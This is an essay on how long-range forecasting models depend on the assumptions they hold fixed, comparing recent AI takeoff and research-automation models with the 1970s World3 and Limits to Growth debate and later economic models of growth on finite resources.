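# How far long-range models of AI takeoff depend on what they hold fixed

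## What a forecasting model holds fixed

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) years or decades ahead often build a model, which is a set of equations that calculates how capable AI systems become, and when, from quantities such as the number of chips and researchers. A model of AI takeoff covers the period in which AI systems do more and more AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. Every model of this kind fixes some things in advance, such as how fast the supply of chips grows, and its results can depend heavily on them. Economists criticized World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, on these grounds in the early 1970s, and the same argument has returned with the takeoff models of the 2020s.

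### Drivers, parameters and form

An *exogenous* variable gets its value from outside the model, and nothing in the model affects it. An *endogenous* variable gets its value from the model's other variables. A *parameter* is a number in an equation that stays constant while the model runs. The *functional form* is the type of equation that links the variables, whatever numbers go into it.

A compact example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Thomas Kwa, the author of the note, spent about 15 hours on the model and its write-up, and it has eight parameters. Its equation for research output is

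R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does half of them, the same staff can put twice the effort into each of the others. Research output and f are endogenous, because more research improves AI systems, which raises f, and a higher f increases research output. Labour and computing power are exogenous, and Kwa sets their paths in advance. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its yearly growth factor declines from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Even if research became a thousand times more productive, labour and computing power would follow the same paths.

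A modeller can therefore fix the path of a driver (chips grow by a set factor each year), the value of a parameter, or the form of the equation. In Kwa's model, the parameter β sets how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. Kwa lets it range from 0.3 to 1, and fixing it at 0.9 moves his central date for 99% automation from 2032 to 2034. The form of the equation can rule out an outcome at every parameter value. In Kwa's model, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the laboratory is never fully automated. The larger model he was simplifying uses a similar curve for coding that levels off at 105% by default, so coding does eventually become fully automated. Kwa rightly calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary", but whether the curve levels off above 100% determines whether full automation of coding can happen in the model.

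That larger model is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and its history gives a rough idea of how much each kind of assumption can matter. When the group rebuilt its April 2025 model, the central date for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that far outperforms a company's whole programming staff, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about one year of the shift to new parameter values and about one year to slower assumed growth in computing power and labour. The remaining three came from changes to the model's structure, specifically how much partly automated research speeds things up and whether experiments need computing power of their own. Some of that structural change was a bug fix. This is one group's accounting of one revision, but it should make a reader wary of error bars. Kwa's simulations draw most parameters from a range but use the same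 path for chips and for labour in every run, so their spread doesn't show what happens if chip production falls short.

### Conditional forecasts

"If computing power keeps growing at this rate, AI will do 99% of AI research by 2032" is a conditional forecast, and most models supply only this kind. An unconditional forecast also has to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance if present trends hold. If the event has a 20% chance when the trends break, and the trends have a 60% chance of holding, its unconditional probability is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%.

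Readers easily mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one, partly because a date is easier to repeat than its conditions. Kwa's summary begins its prediction with "At current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress", but the title of the note omits this condition. The phrase is also easy to misread as a fact about the present, when the forecast assumes that these rates will hold for the next six years. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, and he expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Both exceptions are plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

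Other forecasters state their conditions in passing too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project labelled its new dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which politics could prevent at any time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, says early on that it largely assumes investment and improvement will continue on their present course. It does not work out what would happen if they stopped doing so. Press coverage tends to drop such qualifications. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project had to explain in January 2026 that it had never been confident that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work, would arrive in 2027. Journalists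 had mistaken a scenario with that year in its title for a firm prediction.

A modeller can turn a conditional result into an unconditional one by adjusting it by judgement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it leaves out. Conditional results are still useful for policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts with explicit conditions, such as how the dates move under different levels of investment.

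### Elasticity and substitution

Many of the parameters in dispute are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity of research output to labour is 0.2, 1% more labour gives 0.2% more research. For large changes the elasticity is an exponent, so doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

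The exponents α and ζ in Kwa's equation are elasticities. Values of 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for computing power fall within his ranges. With those values, automating 99% of research tasks raises the effort on each remaining task 100-fold but raises research output only 2.5-fold (100^0.2). Doubling the number of chips would by itself raise output by 62%.

An elasticity describes one input at a time. How well one input can stand in for another is a separate matter, and economists usually handle it with the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With computing power for experiments (E) and research labour (L) as the two inputs, it reads

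R = [aE^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is exactly 1 (the limit as ρ approaches zero), the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = E^a × L^(1−a), which is the form of Kwa's equation. In this form, every doubling of labour multiplies output by the same factor, however much labour there already is.

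The table gives research output when labour grows and computing power stays at 1, with equal weights (a = 0.5).

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

All three columns start from the same point, with an elasticity of output to labour of 0.5. In the σ = 0.5 column, that elasticity falls to about 0.01 by the time labour reaches 100, and output never quite doubles, however many researchers are added. An elasticity measured today is therefore a poor guide to a world with a hundred times as much labour, unless σ is 1.

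Kwa and the AI Futures Project disagree on this point. The AI Futures Project sets ρ between labour and computing power at −0.15, so σ is about 0.87. Lifland did not simply use Cobb-Douglas because it would allow infinite progress from infinite computing power and a fixed staff. Kwa does not find that so implausible, and he adds that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models, too little for the choice to matter much. The arithmetic mostly supports his second point. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in one input multiplies output by 10 under Cobb-Douglas and by 6.8 with ρ at −0.15. For a millionfold rise, the factors are 1,000 and 46. A small difference in ρ therefore hardly affects a forecast date in the early 2030s, but it could determine what the model predicts after that date.

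Using a CES function means assuming that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the same at every mix of inputs. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI research.

### Computing power and algorithms

A forecasting model may or may not separate the different ways AI companies use computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to produce a finished AI system. Experimental compute is used for the trials through which researchers find better methods, and inference compute runs systems after training, including the AI agents that write research code. The distinction matters because compute can be short for one use and not for another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share going to internal coding inference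 had grown 100-fold in six months, but they found no public figure for the share itself.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given performance. One simple way to measure it is by the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Better algorithms cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company triples its chips and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises ninefold.

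Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute is another choice of form. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual equation, capability = A × T (algorithmic efficiency times training compute), with a deliberately extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them. If A and T are both 100, either equation gives 10,000. If A then rises to 10,000 while T stays the same, the usual equation gives a million and the alternative still gives 10,000. They consider the alternative because Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had helped mostly at large scale, which contradicts the simple product. That finding may not settle the matter, because researchers who could count on more compute every year had little reason to look for algorithms that do well on small training runs. They might find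 such algorithms if the supply of new chips stopped.

Much of the debate about a software intelligence explosion depends on what the model holds fixed. Such an explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI systems would improve algorithms, the better algorithms would make better AI systems, and each round would go faster than the one before. A forecaster can think this possible without expecting chip production to stop. They need only think that progress would speed up even if it did.

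### Where takeoff starts and ends

Researchers don't agree on when takeoff starts or ends. Sarma and colleagues contrast two well-known definitions. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by capability, as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes or days. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic output, and called it slow if output doubled over four years before it first doubled within one year. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a week but kept the result off the market, takeoff would have been fast by Bostrom's measure but would not yet have happened by Christiano's.

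Current models define takeoff in still more ways. METR defines it as the period from a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without people, to superintelligence and beyond. The AI Futures Project ends takeoff at superintelligence but uses different starting points. It estimates a 26% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, starting from an "automated coder", which replaces a company's programmers but not its research leaders. When comparing this model with its older one, it starts from the superhuman coder.

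Summaries of a single model can differ as well. The AI Futures Project describes Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model as forecasting the gap between AI that can do 20% of research tasks and AI that can do all of them. The RAND review, which language models largely drafted and the authors checked, describes the same model in two ways. In one passage, the model covers the period from human-level AI to far superhuman systems. In another, it covers the period from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that fully replaces researchers. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes AI progress as having "taken off" if it has accelerated rapidly by 2030, without specifying a level of capability for the start or end of takeoff.

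Suppose AI systems can do 20% of AI research tasks in 2027, all of the coding in 2029 and all of the research in 2031, and that superintelligence follows in 2032. Takeoff lasts four years if measured from 20% to full automation of research, three years if measured from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and one year if measured from full automation of research to superintelligence. Three forecasters who each used a different measure could appear to disagree sharply about the length of takeoff while expecting the same events in the same years.

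### Bringing an assumption inside the model

Common definitions would remove that kind of confusion, but they would not change what the models hold fixed. A modeller can instead make the fixed assumptions endogenous. Rather than assuming a path for chips, the model can let more capable AI raise economic output, which pays for more chips, which in turn improve the AI. Cunningham and colleagues do this in one version of their model, and they list five new elasticities to estimate as a result. One is the response of economic output to AI capability, for which they find little direct evidence. Two link capability to training compute and to data, and two link algorithmic progress to experimental and inference compute. They also assume that the accumulation of compute and data rises one-for-one with output. Among the model's assumptions, a guess about how much AI raises economic output has therefore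 replaced the path for chips.

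## World Dynamics and The Limits to Growth, 1971 to 1974

World2 and World3, the two models at the centre of the 1970s dispute, have fewer variables that follow a path set in advance than Kwa's model does. Population, industry, food and pollution all affect one another, and the models calculate their growth. Critics still accused the modellers of building in their conclusion, because the models gave people very few ways around a shortage.

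Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built World2 using system dynamics, a method he had developed for simulating companies and later cities on a computer. In 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials who worried about global problems. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, he sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working version a few weeks later. He published World2 in *World Dynamics* in 1971. His student Dennis Meadows led the MIT team that built a larger successor, World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented its results to general readers.

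### Stocks, loops and tables

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, like water in a bath. World2 has five stocks: population, capital (factories and machines), natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital that goes into farming. World3 covers the same subjects in more detail, with about a hundred causal links. Each model run starts in 1900. The computer works out what flows into and out of each stock over a short interval, updates the stocks, and repeats this until 2100. Both models treat the world as a single region.

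The flows depend on the stocks, and this creates feedback loops. In a positive loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. More people have more babies, who grow up and have babies too, and factories make the machines for more factories. In a negative loop, a change causes an effect that counteracts it, as when a larger population leaves less food for each person and the death rate rises. In 1970 the positive loops were much stronger than the negative ones. World population stood at 3.6 billion and was growing by 2.1% a year, fast enough to double in 33 years. Industrial production had grown by 7% a year between 1963 and 1968, a rate that doubles it every ten years.

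Many of the links are curves that no simple formula describes, so the modellers entered them as table functions. A table function is a list of points on a graph, from which the computer reads off a value for any input. Often that value is a multiplier. Forrester calculated births in World2 as

births per year = population × 0.04 × M_material × M_food × M_crowding × M_pollution

Each multiplier M equals 1 under 1970 conditions and rises or falls as the material standard of living, food supply, crowding or pollution changes. If the crowding multiplier falls to 0.9 and the pollution multiplier to 0.8 while the other two stay at 1, births fall to 72% of the normal rate. A single multiplier close to zero keeps births low, however favourable the others are.

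Meadows and colleagues treated life expectancy in the same way, with separate effects for food, health services and pollution. They had very little evidence about the effect of pollution, and assumed that a tenfold rise would hardly shorten lives and a hundredfold rise would shorten them a great deal. They tried several other curves first, found that the choice did not change the general course of a run, and kept a cautious one. They held that, throughout the model, the feedback loops mattered much more than the numbers in them, so better data might move the date of a collapse but would not turn it into steady growth.

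World3's fixed assumptions are in its tables. The model calculates population as it runs, but its rule for how pollution shortens lives is the same in 2070 as in 1970 unless the modeller changes it.

### How growth turns into collapse

As reserves shrink in World3, mining companies have to work poorer deposits, so a growing share of the world's capital goes into extracting the same amount of material. That leaves less capital to make everything else, including new machines.

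This can turn growth into decline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world has 300 units of capital, of which 7%, or 21 units, wears out each year. Every 3 units outside mining produce 1 unit of output a year, and a quarter of that output is invested in new capital. If mining ties up 5% of capital, the rest produces 95 units, investment is 23.75, and the capital stock grows. If mining ties up 20%, output is 80 and investment is 20, so the stock starts to shrink. At 40%, investment is only 15 and the world loses 2% of its capital in a year. The same loop that had driven growth now leads to further losses, because less capital means less output, and less output means less investment.

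Delays make the fall steeper. Children take about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after families shrink to replacement size. Some cancer-causing pollutants take up to 20 years to show their effects. Population and pollution therefore keep rising after industry has peaked. By then farming depends on industry for fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, so food production falls while the population is still growing. Meadows and colleagues called this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

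The collapse requires a fixed limit, fast growth towards it and a slow response. If people noticed the limit early and responded at once, growth could level off below it. Critics later attacked the assumptions about the limit and the slow response.

### The runs of 1972

The standard run assumes no major change in the way the world had worked since 1900. The modellers assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, an assumption they considered optimistic. About 95% of the resources of 1900 were still in the ground in 1970. Industry then grew so large that it used up much of the rest within decades, and the capital spiral began. Population fell later, as food and health services declined.

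Meadows and colleagues then removed one obstacle after another.

| Run | What changes | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the reserves in 1900 | Pollution |
| "Unlimited" resources | Doubled reserves, and from 1975 a quarter of the new material per unit of industrial output | Pollution |
| Pollution control | As above, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
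| Higher farm yields | As above, with land yields doubled | Pollution |
| Birth control instead of higher yields | Pollution-control run, with no unwanted births | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Higher yields and birth control combined | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution at once |

Doubling the resources bought little time because growth was exponential. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g, the stock lasts

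T = ln(1 + gS) / g

years. Meadows and colleagues gave the metal chromium as an example. Known reserves would last 420 years at the current rate of use, but only 95 if use kept growing by 2.6% a year, and finding five times as much would extend that to just 154. In the world model, the extra resources also let industry grow bigger, and the bigger industry released more pollution than the environment could absorb. Deaths rose and harvests fell. The "unlimited" run ended in the same way, with a sharper fall in population.

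Pollution control got the world past that crisis, and both population and output per person rose well above their earlier peaks. Then farmland ran out, because cities and factories had taken some of it and intensive farming had eroded more. As food became scarce, capital moved from industry to agriculture, which slowed industry without producing enough food. Doubling the yields relieved the shortage for a while, and industrial output per person briefly came close to the American level of 1970. But industrial output soon quadrupled, which takes 20 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, and this cancelled the fourfold cut in pollution per unit.

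Every run in the table ended in decline before 2100. Meadows and colleagues concluded that technology only moves a growing system to its next limit, and that the world could avoid collapse by deliberately stopping the growth of population and capital. They still thought new technologies such as recycling, pollution control and contraception were vital if people combined them with checks on growth.

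Each technological change in these runs is a single step. The modellers switch it on, usually in 1975, and it never improves again. They made generous assumptions about the size and speed of these steps, and called the resource assumptions "more optimistic than realistic". But growth in these runs does not stop on its own, and a quantity that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow any one-time gain.

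### What the models held fixed

The usual charge is that World3 left out technology, prices and substitution. Each part of it needs some correction.

World3 has no variable called technology. Meadows and colleagues explained that contraceptive pills, high-yield grains and oil rigs affect such different parts of the world that one variable could not represent them all. The model instead includes technology in its individual relationships. Farm yields can rise to seven times their 1900 average as farmers put in more capital, and the original equations already include the new grain varieties of the Green Revolution. Birth control improves as services do. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) quotes the team's later reply to its critics at Sussex, in which the team wrote that it had "[built] technological change into each relationship". It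 had sorted possible technologies into those already in use, those feasible but not yet in use, and those not yet feasible, and had left out the last group. So in World3, existing technology spreads as the world gets richer, but new inventions do not keep raising the limits. This is a severe restriction over 130 years, though a narrower one than leaving out technology altogether.

The Limits to Growth describes resource prices rising as mines run down, but, as Cassen and Cointe point out, its model, World3, has no price mechanism. The growing share of capital used in mining represents higher costs, but nothing represents how buyers respond to them. The amount of material each person uses depends on industrial output per person, following an S-shaped curve based on the history of rich countries. Americans at the time used about seven times the world average. Scarcity doesn't change this relationship,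 so people use less only when industrial output per person falls or the modeller lowers the curve.

The team had built a separate model of chromium with costs, improving mining technology and substitution. In that model, rising costs led users to economize and switch to other metals. By the time mining stopped, after 125 years, they had found substitutes for 60% of the original uses. Doubling the reserves extended the period to 145 years. The modellers had therefore considered substitution, but this is a weak defence of World3, which combines all non-renewable resources into one stock and so has no second resource to switch to. Substitution enters World3 only as part of the one-time cut in material use that makes resources "unlimited". The chromium model also gives the critics some support, since an economy that loses one metal and moves most of its uses to others has not collapsed.

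World3 includes some adaptation. When food runs short, society moves capital into farming. When incomes rise, families want fewer children, after a delay of a generation or two. The model holds other social patterns as they were during the growth of the twentieth century. Meadows and colleagues admitted that people would surely revise these patterns once decline set in, and said that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ends, which excludes the decline on the right-hand side of the graphs.

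### Boyd, Nordhaus and the Sussex group

In a 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd added technology to World2 as a variable. This changes the form of the model, because the limits can now move during a run and the outcome depends on how fast they move.

In 1973 the Yale economist William Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" in the *Economic Journal*, which he followed up in Nordhaus (1992). He compared the relations in World2 with data and then changed its assumptions. He objected that Forrester had modelled humanity as "a population of insentient beings", who could neither invent synthetic materials nor use prices to ration what was scarce. The paper was formally about Forrester's book, but Ugo Bardi, a later defender of the modellers, notes that its criticism plainly covered *The Limits to Growth* as well.

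The longest critique came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, which studied innovation. Its researchers were the first outsiders to get the models' technical documentation. In *Models of doom* (Cole, 1973), they added steady technical improvement to World3. They also argued that the model's treatment of capital left no room for flexible responses, which made overshoot and collapse the typical result whatever else happened. One of them, Marie Jahoda, said the model needed "an extra variable – man".

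Cassen and Cointe report that both Nordhaus and the Sussex group found the models sensitive to small changes in the rate of technological progress, and that some of these changes eliminated the collapse. The formula for the life of a resource shows how this can happen. The standard run assumes a 250-year supply. If industrial output grows by 4% a year, a rate chosen here for illustration, and technology cuts the material needed per unit of output by h a year, resource use grows at 4% minus h.

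| Assumption | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 60 |
| Reserves doubled | 76 |
| Material per unit of output cut to a quarter, once | 93 |
| Both of these | 110 |
| Material per unit falls by 2% every year | 90 |
| Material per unit falls by 4% every year | 250 |
| Material per unit falls by 4.5% every year | Never |

In the last row, use shrinks a little each year, and total future use equals only 200 years of use at today's rate. The resource eventually runs out only below the 4.4% threshold, so a difference of half a percentage point can determine whether it ever does, although no single step in the table has that effect.

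Meadows and colleagues found that their result survived large changes in the numbers, while their critics found it fragile, because the two groups changed different things. Varying reserves, yields and pollution limits changes how high the limits to growth are, but they stay fixed throughout each run. Letting technology improve every year makes those limits rise, and the 1972 runs contained no parameter for that. The claim that structure matters more than numbers therefore holds up, but it counts against the modellers' result, because their critics had changed the structure. A larger programme of parameter tests on World3 came later.

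The critics' alternative, a steady rate of technical progress, needs just as much defending. If material use per unit of output falls by 4.5% a year, it reaches about 1% of its starting level after a century. Perhaps an economy that moves from steel to software could achieve this, but its physical parts will run into limits of their own. Progress would also have to be fast enough for pollution and food at the same time, since World3 collapses if any one of the three fails. The rate of progress is exogenous, so the forecast depends on the value the modeller chooses for it instead of on the fixed tables. The critics had no more direct evidence about that value in 2050 than Meadows and colleagues had about the values in their tables.

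The Sussex group also ran World3 backwards. A model that describes lasting relations should reproduce the past, but running it backwards can magnify small errors in its starting values. Suppose the environment absorbs 10% of the pollution in it each year. An error in the starting amount shrinks by a tenth each year when the model runs forwards, but grows by a ninth each year when it runs backwards, making it 24 times as large after 30 years. A sound model could therefore produce an absurd past. Starting it in an earlier year and running it forwards would be a fairer test.

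Nordhaus's comparison of World2's relations with data has a different problem. Births in the model depend on four multipliers at once, and poor countries have less food as well as less industry, so the birth rates of rich and poor countries don't reveal the effect of any one multiplier. This is also a reason to doubt the model's tables, because whoever filled them in couldn't observe each effect separately either.

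### The replies

Forrester thought most of this missed the point. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said he felt much the same as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had complained that 90% of the reviews of his own book misunderstood it or refused to face its questions. *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) replied in full to Nordhaus in *Policy Sciences*. Cassen and Cointe think Forrester and Nordhaus mostly failed to understand each other. Nordhaus was determined to replace what he called Forrester's "vague and often confusing appellations" with standard economic terms.

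Meadows and colleagues insisted that they were describing types of behaviour. They wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", left the vertical scales off their graphs, and compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing where it will land. This answers critics who wanted accurate populations for a given year. It also partly answers the complaint about thin data, since a rough curve can be good enough for a rough conclusion. But The Limits to Growth also states that under present conditions growth "will certainly stop" within a century, which is a confident forecast, though a conditional one. Their reply also doesn't address the finding that the type of behaviour itself changes when technology keeps improving.

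The model's record up to 1970 does not settle that question either. World3 roughly reproduces the world's development since 1900, but those were years of growth with almost all the resources still in place. They provide little evidence about the parts of the tables that produce the collapse, which cover conditions where most resources are gone and pollution is many times higher.

The modellers replied that technology takes time and money and brings problems of its own. They had good evidence on costs. At one American sugar factory, removing a pound of organic waste cost less than a dollar until 30% of the waste was gone, more than $20 beyond 65%, and $60 at 95%. In one American city, a plan to cut sulphur dioxide by 42% and soot and dust by 66% would cost $7.5 million, while cuts of 48% and 69% would cost $26 million. The modellers also looked at who gained from the Green Revolution. In Mexico,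 3% of the farms accounted for 80% of the rise in farm output, while a landless labourer's working days fell from 194 a year to 100 during the 1950s.

These figures count against anyone who expects technology to remove a limit quickly and for free. They are weaker evidence against the critics' main point, because the sugar factory's costs are those of equipment available around 1970, and steady technical progress would lower the whole curve over time. Delay is a more serious objection to the critics, because a remedy that arrives after the damage may not help. But judging whether it would arrive too late requires comparing the rate of technical improvement with the rate of growth, and World3 does not include a rate of improvement.

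Another reason the team left out future inventions, quoted by Cassen and Cointe, was its unease about "basing the future of our societies on technologies that have not yet been invented". That is sensible advice to a government, but a forecast needs a best estimate of what will be invented, and zero is a poor estimate given the 70 years of history the model had just reproduced. Meadows and colleagues said that they had made the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, and that their model therefore let growth continue for longer than it probably would in reality, but they could make such estimates only for quantities in the model.

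The modellers' last defence was that politicians decide about the long run on the basis of some model, and if it is not on paper it is in their heads, where nobody can check it. Writing the assumptions down exposes them to criticism. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, had gone further and argued that intuition is regularly wrong about how companies, cities and societies react to remedies. This defence is a good answer to anyone who rejects computer models of society altogether, but Nordhaus did not. In an interview in Oltmans (1975), *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he said the MIT team's real contribution was its attempt to be explicit and quantitative. He and the Sussex group could change the assumptions because the team had published them. But when two explicit models give opposite results, the weakness of mental models does not help anyone choose between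 them.

The modellers therefore had good reason to reject the demand for exact dates, and they could fairly say that critics had exaggerated World3's omissions. But they did not answer the criticism that continuing technical progress could change the outcome. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND paper reviewing the dispute, Allen (1975) judged that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's usefulness for making policy. That seems right, though the critics' versions were no more ready for that use. Cassen and Cointe observe that both sides' assumptions about technology reflected beliefs about how well societies adapt. Neither side had derived these assumptions from a study of how particular technologies develop.

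## Bringing substitution and technology into world and climate models, 1974 to 2023

The critics of World3 showed that steady technical progress could prevent the collapse it projected, but they chose the rate of progress themselves. Over the next fifty years, economists worked out how much substitution or progress a finite world would need, and modellers tried to let scarcity, prices and research determine how much would occur.

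### Growth on a finite stock

Groth (2007) describes the earliest of this work as a response to *The Limits to Growth* and says the oil crisis added to the interest. The MIT growth economist Robert Solow told the American Economic Association in December 1973 that he had "been suckered into reading" the book, according to the blogger eoinaldo in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. Solow had already written *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973), which appeared in a journal the next year alongside papers by Joseph Stiglitz and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. All three papers examined whether output must fall in an economy that depends on a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, since its use of that resource must fall towards zero.

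Suppose output is

Y = K^a × R^b

where K is capital and R is the amount of the resource used each year. Labour and technology stay constant. The economy tries to keep output steady and invests the same amount every year, so capital grows along a straight line and consumption stays level. As capital grows, the same output needs less of the resource, and R can fall in proportion to K^(−a/b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, doubling the capital cuts the need for the resource to a quarter. If capital grows each year by 3% of its starting level, total resource use over all future years equals 33 years of use at the starting rate, so any larger stock lasts forever. With the two exponents swapped, doubling the capital saves only 29% of the resource, and total use grows without limit. A stock that would last 250 years at the starting rate would then run out after about 720 years. The total stays finite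 only if a is greater than b, which is Solow's condition that capital must count for more in production than the resource does.

This condition applies to the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Dasgupta and Heal also considered other values. If σ is below 1, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the resource flow, however much capital there is. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the multiple is 2, so a stock of 100 units allows at most 200 units of output in total over all future years. If σ is above 1, the economy can produce without the resource.

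The derivation also assumes that capital never wears out. If a fixed share of it wears out each year, a constant output can maintain only a limited amount of capital. The amount of the resource needed each year then stops falling, so the resource eventually runs out even when a exceeds b, and only better technology can prevent this.

*Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (Stiglitz, 1974) lists three forces that can offset a resource limit: technical change, the substitution of capital for resources, and returns to scale. If technology raises output at a rate h and the economy uses up a fraction μ of the remaining stock each year, output grows at h − bμ when capital is constant, where b is the elasticity of output with respect to resource use. For example, if b is 0.1 and resource use falls by 2% a year, technical progress of 0.2% a year keeps output constant. When population grows and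 capital grows in step with output, Stiglitz's condition for sustaining consumption per person is that h must be at least b times the rate of population growth, provided that the economy depletes the stock slowly enough.

These conditions are demanding if σ is low and very easy to meet if it isn't. But h is still exogenous, as Groth and Schou (2002) point out about Stiglitz's model. Growth theorists later made progress endogenous by letting firms and workers produce knowledge. According to Groth and Schou, the standard models of this kind depend on a "seemingly arbitrary" assumption of exactly constant returns to the inputs that the economy can produce. Growth fades if returns are slightly lower, unless something outside the model sustains it, and keeps accelerating if they are slightly higher. These models therefore replace an assumed rate of progress with an assumed exponent, and the long-run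 result is more sensitive to the exponent.

### Physical limits to substitution

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who applied thermodynamics to production, thought the whole approach ignored physics. Every economic activity turns usable energy and materials into waste, so in his view mankind has a finite endowment, and any luxury today means fewer lives later. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) writes this argument as an equation in which output is the smaller of what labour, capital and the other inputs could produce and what the supply of usable energy allows. In the 1974 models, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in capital can cut the resource need 10,000-fold with no loss of output.

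Herman Daly, a student of Georgescu-Roegen, argued that capital and resources are mostly complements. Machines are made of materials and process other materials, so a carpenter with more saws still needs timber. Ayres and Miller (1980), in *The Role of Technological Change*, put a similar limit into a growth model. Technology in the model is endogenous, because investment in knowledge makes resource use more efficient. But efficiency has an upper limit, because capital must contain some of the resource and replacing worn-out capital takes a continuing flow of it.

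Nordhaus replied that usable energy comes from fuels and sunlight and that any estimate of energy scarcity already includes it, so a separate allowance for entropy would count the same limit twice. He also quoted Georgescu-Roegen's own remark that the world's entire stock of natural resources is worth only a few days of sunlight. This answers the objection well for energy but less completely for materials, because abundant energy makes recycling easier but machines still have to be made from materials.

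In 1997 Stiglitz defended the 1974 models by saying that they were meant for the next 50 or 60 years and that nobody should take their behaviour at infinity literally. The defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the models' strongest result, which depends on that behaviour. Over 60 years, the outcome depends on how far substitution can go within a realistic range, and we cannot determine that from a formula that permits unlimited substitution.

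In *Non-renewable resources, technological change and endogenous growth*, Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019) let mining firms invest in better extraction, which turns unusable deposits into reserves. Reserves therefore depend on investment and need not run out. The model assumes that the lower-grade deposits in the Earth's crust are infinite for all practical purposes. That may well be true of many metals, but the model's result now depends on this assumption, as earlier results depended on a fixed rate of progress.

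### Beyond the Limits and its reviewers

In 1992 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers published *Beyond the Limits*, with an updated World3. Its technology runs partly answered the old complaint about one-time improvements. When resources become scarce, pollution rises too high or food falls short, the simulated society develops better technology. The improvement takes about 20 years to have its full effect and uses capital that could have produced other things. Pollution that grows by 4% a year more than doubles in that time, so a remedy that would have been large enough at the start can arrive too late. But the modellers still chose the delay, the capital cost and the maximum speed of improvement.

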